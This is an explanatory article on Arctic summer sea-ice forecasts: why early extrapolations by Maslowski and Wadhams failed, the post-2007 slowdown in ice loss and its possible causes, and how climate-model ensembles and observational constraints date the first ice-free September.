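The choice of 1996 as the starting year had a basis in the regional model, where the volume hardly changed from 1979 to the mid-1990s and then fell steeply. The difference between the two slopes was statistically significant. If something in the Arctic had permanently changed around 1996, the earlier years would be a poor guide to the future. But internal variability could produce the same pattern by hiding a steady forced decline in the first period and exaggerating it in the second, in which case the steep trend would not last. Twelve years of data are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

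In December 2013 Maslowski played down the 2016 date. He told Pidcock (2013), in *Could Arctic summers be sea ice-free in three years' time?*, that it came from extending past trends, not from his team's new, more complete model, which they had not yet used to predict when an ice-free summer would occur. He added that, contrary to some press reports, it was not a US Navy prediction.

### Wadhams's dates: 2015 and after

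Wadhams was more confident, and he revised his dates more often. A reader of Ed Hawkins's climate science blog, Climate Lab Book (2016), collected Wadhams's statements to the press. The table lists some of these, along with a November 2014 conference talk from *An ice free Arctic* (2014) and a 2016 statement that Hawkins quotes.

| Date of statement | Wording | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | "It might not be as early as 2013 but it will be soon" | well before 2040 |
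| October 2009 | "ice-free in summer within about 20 years" | about 2029 |
| November 2011 | "2015 is a very serious prediction" | 2015 |
| September 2012 | "the summer Arctic (August to September) would become ice-free" | 2015–16 |
| August 2014 | "very likely" to have less than 1 million square kilometres of ice | mid-September 2015 |
| November 2014 | "one would expect the summer sea ice to disappear" | 2020 |
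| August 2016 | "the central Arctic will be ice-free" | 2017 or 2018 |

None of these statements is conditional on emissions or anything else. The August 2014 forecast is the easiest to score because it gives a threshold, a date and a probability, though only in words. The last forecast is easier to fulfil than the others because by then Wadhams meant that a ship could cross the North Pole, which could happen with much ice left elsewhere.

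Wadhams based his forecast of an ice-free summer in 2015 on an exponential curve fitted to the PIOMAS figures. This curve gets steeper as it falls, so it reaches zero sooner than a straight line would. At a Royal Society workshop in 2014, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt asked him whether the extrapolation had any physical basis. According to Schmidt, Wadhams said no but kept to his forecast for 2015, with less than a year to go.

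"No models here," Wadhams told the conference in November 2014, referring to ice thickness measured from submarines. "This is data." But submarines measure only parts of the ocean at certain times, and the PIOMAS series that he had extended to 2015 is the output of a computer model. Extending the curve also meant assuming that whatever had been shrinking the ice would keep doing so in the same pattern.

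In an international comparison of forecasts in June 2015, Wadhams predicted a sea ice extent of 0.98 million square kilometres for that September. The actual extent was 4.6 million.

### How the choice of years sets the date

Anyone can repeat the exercise with NSIDC's September averages for extent, which are more reliable than the volume figures because satellites measure extent directly. From 2001 to 2012 the average was 5.27 million square kilometres, and the best-fitting straight line falls by 0.219 million a year. The line passes through 5.27 at the midpoint of the period, 2006.5, and has another 4.27 million to fall before it reaches 1 million. That takes 19.5 years, so it gets there in 2026. Longer periods give much later dates:

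| Years fitted | Change (million km² a year) | Line reaches 1 million km² |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2012 | −0.219 | 2026 |
| 1979–2012 | −0.087 | 2056 |
| 1979–2026 | −0.075 | 2067 |

For 2026 the calculation uses the daily minimum of 4.60 million instead of the monthly average, which is always a little higher. Using the average would move the last date by less than a year.

The 2026 minimum was more than four times what the first line predicted. Yet the line matches the 12 years it was based on well, accounting for 76 percent of the variation in them. It is so steep partly because it starts in 2001, which had the most September ice since 1996, and ends in 2012, which had the least on record. Fitted without 2012, it would reach 1 million square kilometres in 2029.

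Dates projected from long records also shift as years are added. A line fitted to 1979–2006 reaches the threshold in about 2096, which agrees with Weather Underground's estimate from the same years that a steady decline would leave the summer ocean ice-free by 2100. Adding the six Septembers from 2007 to 2012 makes the date 40 years earlier, about 2056, and adding the next 14 makes it 11 years later, 2067. The 2067 date is therefore no safer as a forecast. It is only when the ice would reach the threshold if the average pace of the past 48 years continued.

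Even the steepest of these lines gives a date ten years after Maslowski's 2016. The result depended as much on what was measured as on which years were used. Because the method gives such different answers for the extent and the volume of the same ice, a forecaster needs a physical reason for preferring one of them.

### What other specialists said at the time

Schweiger and his co-authors made these objections in April 2012, before that year's record low. Their group publishes the PIOMAS figures and had good reason to defend them, but they warned against extrapolating them. They argued that a forecaster needs a physical reason for the shape of the curve and a record long enough to average out natural swings. Straight lines and exponential curves both fail the first requirement, because in climate models the decline levels off as the last thick ice persists near Greenland.

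To test the second requirement, they took several runs of one climate model that had the same greenhouse gases and differed only in their internal variability. They treated each run as if it were the real Arctic, fitted an S-shaped curve to the years 1979–2011, and extended it. The curves differed vastly, although the forced trend was the same in every run. They concluded that natural variability over about 30 years may make prediction by extrapolation "hopeless".

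The UK's Met Office took the same view in evidence it submitted in August 2012. Arctic News, a campaigning blog that disagreed, quotes the Met Office in *UK Met Office keeps downplaying significance of events in the Arctic* (2012) as saying that extending short-term volume trends "is not a reliable way" to predict an ice-free Arctic. In 2025, Schmidt recalled that almost everyone in the field had been unconvinced since Maslowski's 2007 talk, and the documents from 2012 support this.

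Not every expert thought the early dates absurd. Overland and Wang (2013), in *When will the summer Arctic be nearly sea ice free?*, compared three ways of estimating the date:

| Approach | Nearly ice-free summer |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating the volume | 2020 or earlier |
| Assuming several more big melts like those of 2007 and 2012 | 2030, give or take 10 years |
| Climate models | 2040 or later |

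They did not think one could clearly choose between these, because the choice depends on how much weight one gives to data versus models. But they argued that most models projected the loss too slowly, and concluded that it would very likely come in the first half of the century, possibly within a decade or two.

The first approach has failed. The second still has until 2040, but its central estimate looks doubtful. Carbon Brief's *Arctic summers could be nearly ice free by 2050* explains that the ocean could be nearly ice-free by 2028 if big melts continued to come every five years. The next ones would have been due around 2017 and 2022, but no September since 2012 has set a new record low.

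Serreze also took a middle position. In December 2013 he told Pidcock that an essentially ice-free summer by 2016 was "extremely unlikely", but he stood by his own statement that it could happen as early as 2030. He agreed with Maslowski that the IPCC's models had shortcomings. A scientist could therefore think the models projected ice loss too slowly and still reject the 2016 forecast.

Hawkins's criticism in August 2016 was mainly about how Wadhams made and handled his forecasts. Wadhams had written that most people expected a record low that year, but none of the groups in the international comparison was forecasting one. As far as Hawkins knew, Wadhams had also not published the method behind his figure of 0.98 million for 2015. Hawkins wanted scientists to make predictions to test their understanding, then acknowledge when they were wrong and work out why. He himself thought an ice-free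 summer could well come earlier than the models projected.

### The $1,000 bet

In December 2007 Romm wrote that the Arctic would be essentially ice-free by 2030 and that he would bet on 2020. James Annan, William Connolley and Brian Schmidt, three other bloggers who accepted that the climate was warming, bet against him and shared the $1,000 stake equally. Romm described Annan and Connolley as climate experts.

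Under the terms, Romm would win if the ice extent fell below 10 percent of the average yearly minimum for 1979–2000 on even a single day by the end of 2020. That threshold, roughly 0.7 million square kilometres, is stricter than the usual 1 million. The bet would be void if two or more volcanic eruptions at least as powerful as that of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 occurred before then, since these could temporarily cool the climate.

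Romm put the odds at 2 to 1 or better in his favour. He cited Maslowski's work, the fact that the ice was melting faster than the models had projected, and his own view that Arctic ice would not shrink at a steady rate. In *Another bet on not so much climate* (2007), James Annan wrote that he had no strong view on what the ice would do in the near term, so he thought it unreasonable to assume that all the models and research were badly wrong.

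Romm lost the bet. The ice came closest to the threshold in 2012, when the daily minimum was 3.39 million square kilometres, and the 2020 minimum was 3.74 million, according to the Met Office's *Briefing on Arctic sea ice* (2020). Both are about five times the threshold. In *Don't climate bet against the house*, Gavin Schmidt (2021) lists the bet as a win for the other three but notes that it had not been paid out by February 2021.

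Romm suspected in 2010 that Maslowski would have preferred to bet on volume. Extent was better for settling an argument because both sides could look it up in NSIDC's records.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The last column below gives the average extent for September, so it is not an exact test of every forecast. Romm's bet depended on a single day, in 2010 Maslowski defined "ice-free" by volume, and Wadhams's 2016 statement concerned only the central Arctic.

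| Forecast | Target date | Observed September extent (million km²) |
|---|---|---|
| Maslowski, 2007 | 2013 | 5.2 |
| Maslowski and colleagues, 2012 | 2016 ± 3 years | 4.5 in 2016; lowest in the range 4.4, in 2019 |
| Wadhams, 2011 to August 2014 | 2015 or 2016 | 4.6 in 2015; 4.5 in 2016 |
| Wadhams, November 2014 | 2020 | 3.9 |
| Wadhams, 2016 | 2017 or 2018 | 4.8 in both years |
| Romm, 2007 | by the end of 2020 | 3.9 in 2020; lowest 3.6, in 2012 |

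## Why the Arctic's summer ice has lasted

Maslowski and Wadhams expected the volume of Arctic ice to keep falling fast until none was left in summer, but the loss slowed sharply. Although the ocean still has far less summer ice than in the 1980s, the September minimum has hardly fallen since 2007. Researchers disagree about how much of this slowdown is due to chance.

### The record to 2026

No year since 2012 has come close to the record low set that September. According to NSIDC, the 2026 minimum of 4.60 million square kilometres tied with 2008, 2010 and 2025 as the tenth lowest in nearly 48 years of satellite data. The 20 lowest minimums all occurred in the last 20 years, but the minimums over that period show no significant trend.

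All of this can be true because the amount of ice can stay low without continuing to fall. The ice dropped to a lower level in 2007 and has fluctuated around it since. Tenth place makes 2026 an ordinary year among the most recent 20, but Thoman points out that its minimum was still nearly 15 percent below that of any year before 2007.

In 2007 alone, the average September ice extent fell by an exceptional 1.6 million square kilometres, or 27 percent, according to *Regime Shift in Arctic Ocean Sea-Ice Extent* (Stern, 2025). A trend therefore depends heavily on whether its period starts before or after the drop. The figures in the table are Stern's, except the one for 2005–2024, which comes from *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years* (England, Polvani and colleagues, 2025).

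| Years | Change in September extent (million km² a decade) |
|---|---|
| 1979–2006 | −0.55 |
| 1979–2024 | −0.78 |
| 2005–2024 | −0.35 |
| 2007–2024 | −0.10 |

The trend line through the whole record is steeper than the one that stops in 2006, even though the added years are nearly flat, because it includes the drop between the two periods. The last two trends are not significantly different from zero, but that doesn't prove the loss has stopped. Given the uncertainty Stern reports, the trend since 2007 is consistent with anything from a loss of about 0.5 million square kilometres a decade to a gain of 0.3 million.

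The flat total also hides regional differences. Thoman finds that the minimum has recovered a little in the seas north of Asia over the past six years and has stayed level on the Pacific side for 15 years. On the Atlantic side it has been falling since the 1990s.

### What speeds the loss and what slows it

The best-known feedback in the Arctic concerns albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects. Ice reflects much of the sunlight that reaches it, while dark open water absorbs most of it. When ice melts early in the summer, the exposed water warms, melts more of the surrounding ice and takes longer to freeze in autumn. If nothing opposed this feedback, one summer of very heavy melting could leave the ocean too warm for the ice to return. The ice would then have passed a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a change becomes abrupt and irreversible.

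Two other feedbacks counteract the loss of ice, mainly in autumn and winter. Ice insulates the sea from the much colder air above, so an ocean without ice loses its heat quickly in autumn. Once the surface freezes, heat escapes more easily through thin ice than through thick ice, so thin ice grows faster. A thin cover can therefore regain much of its lost thickness in a single winter.

Geography also helps, because most of the ice that now survives until September lies north of 76°N. Thoman notes that strong solar heating lasts for a much shorter part of the year there than farther south.

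### Removing all the ice in a model

To find out which feedbacks prevail, Tietsche, Notz and colleagues (2011), in *Recovery mechanisms of Arctic summer sea ice*, converted all the Northern Hemisphere's sea ice in a climate model to seawater on 1 July of a chosen year, then let the model run undisturbed. They chose the date that would have the greatest effect. If they had removed the ice earlier, the sea would have refrozen at once, and if they had removed it later, the open water would have had less time in the sun. They ran the experiment three times around each of the years 1980, 2000, 2020, 2040 and 2060, in a simulated climate that was warming throughout.

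The ocean stayed largely open until November, but September ice extent returned to its normal range in the fifth year after the removals around 1980, the fourth year after those around 2000, and the second year after those around 2020 and 2040. The later recoveries were faster, probably because the normal ice cover was thinner by then and there was less to replace.

The heat flows in the 2020 runs explain the recovery. In July and August each square metre of open water absorbed about 25 watts more sunlight than in the undisturbed run and gave off only about 5 watts more heat. By November it was giving off almost 40 watts more. The top 50 metres of the ocean had warmed by an extra 1.3°C during the summer, but only 0.3°C came from extra heat entering at the surface. The rest came from heat that would normally have melted ice. In November the surface water was back at freezing point, and the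 air above it was up to 11°C warmer than usual. The warm air radiated more heat to space, and less heat flowed in from the south.

Tietsche and colleagues concluded that a tipping point for summer sea ice is unlikely to exist. RealClimate (2011), a blog written by climate scientists, concluded more generally that the prevailing climate largely determines the extent of the ice, and that the albedo feedback alone is too weak to keep it very low. A runaway collapse, in which one extreme summer leads to the permanent loss of the ice, therefore looks implausible. But the ice returns only to the level the climate of the time supports. In Tietsche and colleagues' model, without any interference, the ocean was typically ice-free in late summer from 2070 onward.

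The experiment used one model with a coarse grid, but it has some support. In 2007 David Schröder and William Connolley removed the ice from a simulated preindustrial climate, and the ice recovered within a few years. Real Arctic ice has made a similar recovery on a smaller scale. Its average September extent rose from a record low of 3.57 million square kilometres in 2012 to 5.2 million in 2013.

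Sea ice loss can be reversible and still be very fast. *Identifying Arctic states vulnerable to rapid ice loss* (2026) describes a simulation in which September extent falls from about 5 million square kilometres to less than 1 million in five years. Such events occur when strong forced loss coincides with internal variability that also reduces the ice, and they need no runaway feedback. In the six climate models used, the frequency of these events ranged from about once per run to once in every four runs. Satellites have not yet recorded one. Even the 2007 drop does not meet the definition, because the extent did not keep falling in the following years.

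The researchers trained a neural network to recognise the conditions that precede these events in the models, then applied it to data on the real Arctic. Its measure of vulnerability has been rising since 2014, mainly because the ice in the Beaufort and Chukchi seas, north of Alaska, has thinned. They warn that the measure can be used only to compare one year with another, not to estimate the probability of an event.

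### What happened to the volume

The early dates were based on ice volume, so volume is the fairest test of them. Maslowski arrived at 2016 by assuming that autumn volume would keep falling by 1,120 cubic kilometres a year. England and colleagues found that between 2010 and 2024 the average annual volume in PIOMAS fell by only about 400 cubic kilometres a *decade*. (Their paper gives the unit as millions of cubic kilometres, which must be a mistake for thousands.) That is a seventh of the rate for 1979–2024 and not significantly different from zero.

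This result also depends on the starting year. Campitelli (2025), in *The Arctic might not be in a new regime*, finds that ice volume kept falling after 2007 and that a levelling-off is arguable only from about 2010.

Thickness measurements suggest that the loss has not quite stopped. In *Dramatic slowdown in melting of Arctic sea ice surprises scientists*, a Guardian article republished on e-mc2.gr, Andrew Shepherd of Northumbria University says October ice has thinned by 0.6 centimetres a year since 2010. He concludes that the volume is still shrinking even if the area is not. Over 6 million square kilometres of ice, that thinning amounts to 36 cubic kilometres a year, or 360 a decade, which agrees well with the PIOMAS figure.

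The loss of ice volume slowed, and the extent did not collapse to match the earlier decline in volume. A likely reason for the slowdown is that much of that decline came from losing old, thick ice, which takes years to build up again. *Regime shift in Arctic Ocean sea ice thickness* (Sumata, de Steur and colleagues, 2023) reports, from three decades of monitoring in the Fram Strait, that the share of thick, deformed ice fell by half in 2007 and had not recovered.

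With most of that ice gone, the summer cover depends mainly on how much ice grows each winter and melts the following summer. Climate.us' *Arctic sea ice 2026 summer minimum extent tied for 10th lowest* (2026) calls this a "new normal" balance. If that is right, Maslowski and Wadhams fitted their curves to a period when the Arctic Ocean was losing its thick ice, then assumed that the summer ice would keep shrinking at the same pace after the thick ice was gone.

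### How unusual a 20-year pause is

England and colleagues tested whether internal variability could produce a slowdown this long. They first found that from 2005 to 2024, September extent fell by 0.35 million square kilometres a decade in NSIDC's data and by 0.29 million in a European dataset. These rates are a quarter to a fifth of the fastest 20-year loss on record, from 1993 to 2012. The slowdown appeared in every month.

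They then searched all the available large ensembles, which are sets of at least ten runs of the same climate model under the same scenario. The average of a set estimates the forced trend, and the spread shows how far internal variability can make ice loss differ from that trend. They counted the runs that lost less ice than the real Arctic over the same 20 years.

The share averaged nearly 20 percent across the models, ranging from zero to about 40 percent. The two models that never produced such a pause are both highly sensitive to greenhouse gases, and their forced loss is too strong for internal variability to hide. The average barely changed when the researchers kept only the models that passed various tests of realism.

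In the model runs where ice loss had paused, the pause had a nearly 1 in 2 chance of lasting another five years after 2024, and a 1 in 4 chance of lasting another ten. These odds are rough, since they varied by about 25 percentage points between models. They may also be too high, because the calculation left out models in which pauses were rare. After the pause, these runs tended to lose ice faster than the others. By the mid-2030s, they had hardly any more ice, on average, than runs that had never paused.

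In the University of Exeter's *Temporary slowdown in melting of Arctic sea ice, study finds*, Mark England, the study's lead author, compares the ice loss to a ball bouncing down a hill, an analogy he credits to Ed Hawkins. The ball can briefly fly upwards or sideways, but it still ends up at the bottom. The slope of the hill represents the forced trend, and the bounces represent internal variability.

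### Other explanations

Stern argues that the same record shows a lasting change. In his view, a "regime shift" occurred in 2007, when the Arctic lost much of its old, thick ice, and a straight line no longer describes the record. To test this, he took the yearly departures from the line for 1979–2024, shuffled them 10,000 times and measured the trend over the last 18 years each time. Only 16 of the shuffled records had a final trend at least as flat as the real one.

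That is less than 0.2 percent, compared with the nearly 20 percent that England and colleagues found. The studies used different periods, and Stern's trend was flatter and so harder to match. They also modeled chance differently. Shuffling scatters the high and low years at random, so it rarely puts many high years together at the end. Climate models include slow swings in the oceans and winds that can offset the ice loss for a decade or more. Stern checked that one year's departure from the trend does not predict the next year's, but slow swings are hard to detect in 46 years of noisy data. His result is good evidence against a straight-line decline with random yearly noise, but much weaker evidence against a forced decline with slow natural swings.

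Campitelli, a researcher at Monash University in Australia, doubts that the change in 2007 is as clear as it looks. The difference between the trends before and after that year is only just significant for September (p = 0.046) and not significant for yearly averages (p = 0.10). Stern chose 2007 because of how the data looked that year, so even the September evidence is probably weaker than its p-value indicates. Campitelli also found that a smooth S-shaped curve, on which the loss slows gradually, fits the September record as well as Stern's broken line does, but admits having no firm explanation for why the loss would level off with so much ice left.

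Other researchers have looked for the particular winds and currents behind the slowdown:

- **North Atlantic winds.** HKUST, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reports that Cen Wang, Hui Su and colleagues linked the slowdown to the North Atlantic Oscillation, a fluctuating difference in air pressure between the Azores and Iceland. Since the early 2010s it has been in a phase that carries less heat and moisture into the Arctic. They expect this phase to peak between 2030 and 2040, after which the loss could speed up.
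- **North Pacific warming.** According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *New Study Reveals North Pacific Warming Slows Arctic Summer Sea Ice Loss* (2025), a team led by Bi Haibo traced the slowdown to rapid warming of the North Pacific. In *How Pacific Warming Put the Brakes on Arctic Sea Ice Loss*, the team explains that the warm water sets off waves in the atmosphere, which change the Arctic winds so that they pile up ice in the central ocean.
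- **Weaker Atlantic currents.** The currents that carry warm water north through the Atlantic may be slowing down and bringing less heat to the ice. *Migration of the intertropical convergence zone driven by ocean circulation changes* treats this as one possible cause.
- **Forest fires.** England and colleagues discuss an experiment in which one model's September ice recovered rapidly once researchers included the smoke from recent northern fires. A similar experiment with another model seemed to show the opposite.

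The HKUST team found a correlation of 0.92 between the North Atlantic Oscillation and September ice, but the satellite record is too short to make this strong evidence. The fluctuation takes decades, so the record covers no more than one or two swings. Bi's team has the advantage of an experiment in which an atmospheric model, given only the observed North Pacific temperatures, reproduced the change in air pressure over the Arctic. But the team attributes most of the Pacific warming to greenhouse gases. If that is right, greenhouse gases caused part of the slowdown, and it may not reverse as a natural swing would.

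Cai, You and colleagues (2026), in *Role of Atlantic multidecadal variability in modulating Arctic sea ice loss*, found that outside drivers such as greenhouse gases account for only about 69 percent of the observed loss in most of their models. They attribute much of the rest to a natural warming of the North Atlantic. That ocean is still in its warm phase, so this warming does not explain why the loss has slowed. But if it helped cause the steep decline before 2012, the trend that Maslowski and Wadhams extended was partly temporary. Cai and colleagues calculate that a switch to the cool phase would slow future loss by nearly 29 percent.

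England and colleagues could not rule out a change in the forced trend either. Over the past two decades, it had weakened modestly in about half of their models and strengthened in the rest. But in over 85 percent of the models, the forced loss was larger than the loss satellites observed, which implies that internal variability slowed the actual loss.

### Does the pause refute the warming explanation?

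In climate models, greenhouse warming can cause a long-term decline without removing ice every year or even every decade, so the pause is not strong evidence against warming as the cause. The runs with pauses have the same rising greenhouse gases as those without, and all of them eventually return to the long-term decline. England and colleagues think the ice would probably have grown since 2005 without human influence.

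The pause does count against some narrower claims, such as that the real climate behaves like the two models that never produced a pause, or that emissions can predict the loss in a particular decade. In the Guardian article, Julienne Stroeve of University College London estimates that each tonne of carbon dioxide has removed about 2.5 square metres of September ice since 1979. At roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, that is a million square kilometres a decade, about three times the rate of loss between 2005 and 2024. The rule describes the long-term average well, but it would have badly overestimated the loss over those 20 years.

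Chan, Silvano and Josey (2026), in *Record-low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea-ice decline*, report that the average extent for February and March fell by 0.93 million square kilometres between 2024 and 2025, the largest one-year drop on record for that part of the year. It recovered by only a third of that in 2026. With these two winters included, the 20-year winter trends are significant again, so the pause no longer holds all year round, although it continues in September. A finding of "no significant trend" over 20 years can support only weak conclusions, since two unusual winters were enough to overturn this one.

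A study of observations from 1950 to 2024, summarised in ICCI's *Over Four Decades of Winter Arctic Sea Ice Loss* (2026), directly separated the human and natural causes of winter ice loss. It found that human-caused warming accounted for most of the decline since 1980 across large parts of the Arctic.

### Was the pause expected all along?

Before anyone knew how long this pause would last, some scientists had written that pauses were possible. In 2011 Jennifer Kay, Marika Holland and Alexandra Jahn found that two of six runs of one model had no significant trend in September ice from 1979 to 2005. They concluded that the ice could even expand for a couple of decades before the middle of the century. Their paper appeared a year before the record low of 2012, when many people were asking whether the models underestimated the speed of ice loss.

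In 2015, Neil Swart and colleagues used a larger set of models and found that seven-year pauses in ice loss were common even under high emissions, and that pauses lasting decades were plausible under medium or low emissions. The pause from 2007 to 2013 had prompted the study, so the finding was partly hindsight. But that pause has since continued for much longer than the period they set out to explain.

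Neither paper forecast that the ice would stop declining in 2007 or any other year. A pause was possible in the models but was not the most likely outcome, since about four in five of the runs that England and colleagues examined lost more ice than the real Arctic did. They concede that after the record lows of 2007 or 2012 "it would take a rather brave person" to predict a sustained slowdown.

In 2015 Stephen Yeager and colleagues did make a prediction of that kind, but for winter ice. They used the state of the North Atlantic to predict that ice loss on the Atlantic side of the Arctic would slow over the following decade, and it did. They had a physical reason to expect this, because the ocean stores heat for years, so its present state contains some information about future ice.

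## How climate models date the first ice-free summer

Researchers now date the first ice-free summer mainly by running climate models many times and recording when the ice in each run first falls below 1 million square kilometres. This gives a range of years. In most recent estimates, the first ice-free September occurs by about 2050, but it could come in the 2030s or well after mid-century.

The models have also been wrong, but in the opposite direction from Maslowski and Wadhams. In the early 2000s, nearly all of them underestimated how fast the Arctic was losing ice.

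### From many runs to a range of years

Dating the first ice-free September with an ensemble takes four steps:

1. Choose a climate model and a scenario for future emissions.
2. Run the model many times from almost identical starting conditions.
3. In each run, find the first September in which the average ice cover is below the threshold.
4. For each year, work out the share of runs that have crossed the threshold by then. If 20 out of 40 runs have crossed by 2042, the model gives a 50 percent chance of an ice-free September by 2042 under that scenario.

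*How predictable is the timing of a summer ice-free Arctic?* (Jahn, Kay and colleagues, 2016) used 40 runs of one American model to date the first ice-free September under high emissions. The runs differed only by changes the size of a rounding error to the conditions in 1920. Because the climate is chaotic, these differences grew until each run had its own sequence of warm and cold years. The first ice-free September came in 2032 in the earliest run, in 2053 in the latest, and between 2040 and 2044 in most. The 21-year spread comes from internal variability alone, since the physics and the emissions were the same in every run.

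Another 15 runs, under medium emissions, crossed between 2043 and 2058. The two ranges overlap so much that it would be hard to tell from the date of the first ice-free September whether emissions had been high or medium. Emissions make a much bigger difference to what happens afterwards. Every September was ice-free from the late 2060s under high emissions, whereas only a few of the medium-emissions runs had reached that state by 2080.

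Jahn and colleagues also checked whether better knowledge of today's ice would narrow the range of dates. They compared the runs' past and present ice extent, thickness, volume and trends with the order in which the runs became ice-free, and found no relationship. The first and last runs to become ice-free swapped places at least once after 2015. This suggests that the record lows of 2007 and 2012 were a poor guide even to the decade in which the ice would disappear.

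Using only a few climate model runs can make the date of the first ice-free summer look more certain than it is. In 2013 Liu and colleagues narrowed the date to 2054–2058. Jahn and colleagues consider that range too narrow and suspect it came from using only one run of each model.

Different models disagree even more than runs of the same model do. These results are all for the same high-emission scenario:

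| Model | Runs | First ice-free September |
|---|---|---|
| CanESM2 | 5 | 2015–2028 |
| CNRM-CM5 | 5 | 2027–2037 |
| CESM1 (the 40 runs above) | 40 | 2032–2053 |
| EC-EARTH | 10 | 2058–2065 |
| CCSM4 | 6 | 2060–2075 |
| CSIRO | 10 | after 2100 |

A range that combines several models therefore reflects both chance, which nobody can remove, and disagreement about how the ice responds to warming, which better models could reduce. Some of these models can soon be tested. For example, if no September up to 2028 is ice-free, the real ice will have lasted longer than it did in any of CanESM2's five runs.

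### When the models were too slow

*Arctic sea ice decline* (Stroeve, Holland and colleagues, 2007) compared the observed loss of September ice with the loss simulated by the models used for the IPCC's 2007 report. The comparison included only the 13 models whose average ice extent was within 20 percent of the observed extent.

| Years | Observed trend (% a decade) | Average of the models (% a decade) | Runs with a similar trend |
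|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–2006 | −7.8 | −2.5 | none |
| 1979–2006 | −9.1 | −4.3 | 5 of 29 |
| 1995–2006 | −17.9 | −6.6 | 6 |

The models projected the first ice-free September anywhere from 2050 to well beyond 2100. In the same year, Maslowski named 2013. None of the models' dates has passed yet, so the models have so far failed only at simulating the past. But a model that loses ice too slowly will usually also reach an ice-free September too late, and Stroeve and colleagues concluded that the ocean would more likely become ice-free well within this century.

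There are two possible explanations for why the models simulated slower Arctic ice loss than satellites recorded. The first is chance: unusual winds between 1989 and 1995 pushed much of the Arctic's thick ice into the Atlantic, and the thinner ice left behind melted more easily. The second is that the models responded too weakly to greenhouse gases. Most did not represent the mixture of thick and thin ice within a grid cell, which affects how fast the ice melts and grows, and many simulated the ocean poorly. The two models that best matched the satellite record used more sophisticated representations of sea ice.

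If the average of the models was right about the effect of greenhouse gases, the gases had caused only about half of the ice loss since 1979, and chance had caused the rest. But no model run lost as much ice between 1953 and 2001 as the real Arctic did, even though that period excludes the very low years that followed. Chance alone was therefore unlikely to explain the other half.

Later evidence suggests that both explanations were partly right. The next generation of models still lost too little ice for each tonne of carbon dioxide, even when researchers averaged over decades to remove most of the internal variability. The 2024 review by Jahn and colleagues also cites research in which natural changes in the winds may have strengthened the September loss by up to 50 percent, which would mean that the decline Maslowski and Wadhams extrapolated was temporarily sped up.

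### What newer models changed

Modelling centres around the world run the same experiments in rounds of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). The models in the 2007 comparison came from its third round. In *Arctic Sea Ice in CMIP6*, Notz and the SIMIP Community (2020) compared them with models from the fifth and sixth rounds. SIMIP is the part of CMIP that deals with sea ice.

In the fifth round, only 3 of 40 models lost more ice per tonne of carbon dioxide than the real Arctic. In the sixth, 10 of 40 did, so the errors were less one-sided and the average was closer to the observations. This may not mean that the models' physics had improved, because the sixth round also used different estimates of past pollution and other influences on the climate, including an estimate of ozone's warming effect that was about 80 percent higher than before.

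A realistic rate of ice loss can also hide errors. Models that lost a realistic amount of ice tended to warm the planet too much, while those with realistic warming tended to lose too little ice. Notz and the SIMIP Community list only 13 models that got both right. In the others with realistic ice loss, two errors cancelled out, as in the slow scenario for Glacier National Park.

### Selecting and scaling the models

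Because the models disagree, researchers use observations to correct the range. The simplest method is to discard the models that fit the past badly. Notz and the SIMIP Community kept the models whose runs were consistent with both the September ice area observed in 2005–2014 and the observed ice loss per tonne of carbon dioxide. Under high emissions, the full set of models gave dates from before 2014 to after 2100, while the selected models gave dates from 2015 to 2052.

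The predicted date depends partly on which tests researchers use to select models. According to Jahn and colleagues, one group's date moved ten years earlier when it tested models on how much heat the ocean carries north as well as on sea ice. Maslowski argued in 2007 that models underestimated this heat, so he may have been right about the models even though his date was wrong. Researchers have not agreed on which tests matter most.

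Kim, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Observationally-constrained projections of an ice-free Arctic even under a low emission scenario*, scaled the models instead of discarding any for losing ice too slowly. They calculated the factor needed to make the models' response to greenhouse gases match the observed ice loss from 1979 to 2019, then applied it to the projections. For September the factor was above one, so the ice disappeared sooner. The models' average fell below the ice-free threshold between the 2030s and 2050s in all four emissions scenarios. Without scaling, it never did so in the lowest-emission scenario.

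To test the method, they treated each of 60 model runs in turn as the real Arctic and used the other models to predict its ice area in 2031–2050. Scaling reduced the typical error from 0.95–1.39 million square kilometres to 0.71–0.88 million, which is still large compared with the ice-free threshold of 1 million. The correlation between the predicted and simulated areas was between 0.44 and 0.57, so the predictions accounted for only a fifth to a third of the variation between runs.

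In most cases, the uncertainty range for the scaling factor also included 1, so the models may have needed no correction. Internal variability could explain why the real Arctic lost more ice than they simulated.

### Ice loss per tonne of carbon dioxide

In 2016 Notz and Stroeve plotted the 30-year average of September Arctic sea ice area against the total carbon dioxide that people had emitted, and the points lay close to a straight line. Between 1953 and 2015, the ice shrank by 3.0 ± 0.3 square metres for each tonne emitted. Climate models simulated an average loss of only 1.75 square metres per tonne.

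A proposed physical explanation for the straight-line relationship between carbon dioxide emissions and sea ice loss is based on the heat balance at the edge of the ice. There, incoming sunlight and heat from the air balance the heat that the surface gives off. Extra carbon dioxide increases the heat from the air, so the edge moves north until weaker sunlight restores the balance. The area of ocean north of a given latitude shrinks roughly in step with the yearly sunlight there, so each additional tonne of carbon dioxide removes about the same area of ice.

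Notz calculated for Carbon Brief in 2016 that it would take another 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to remove nearly all the remaining September ice. About 3 million square kilometres were left, and he assumed that each tonne emitted would melt 3 square metres.

The same calculation with newer figures, and with the usual threshold instead of zero, goes as follows:

1. The typical September ice area in 2015–2022 was 3.3 million square kilometres, according to Jahn and colleagues. That is 2.3 million above the threshold.
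2. At 3 square metres a tonne, losing 2.3 million square kilometres takes about 770 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.
3. At roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, that takes 19 years.

Counting from 2019, the middle of the period, puts the first ice-free summer in 2038. But the area of September ice has hardly changed since then. If it is still typically 3.3 million square kilometres, counting from 2026 gives 2045. Using Stroeve's more recent figure of 2.5 square metres per tonne moves the two dates to 2042 and 2049.

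These years reflect only the long-term trend. Internal variability could bring the first ice-free September much earlier or later. The dates also assume that emissions stay at their present level.

Other gases also contribute to the ice loss. Jahn and colleagues cite an estimate that chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants and propellants that damaged the ozone layer, caused about 48 percent of the forced loss of September ice between 1979 and 2005. The rule attributes their effect to carbon dioxide. Because countries have phased these chemicals out, each tonne of carbon dioxide may be accompanied by less ice loss in future. By another estimate in the review, the phase-out has already delayed the first ice-free summer by about ten years.

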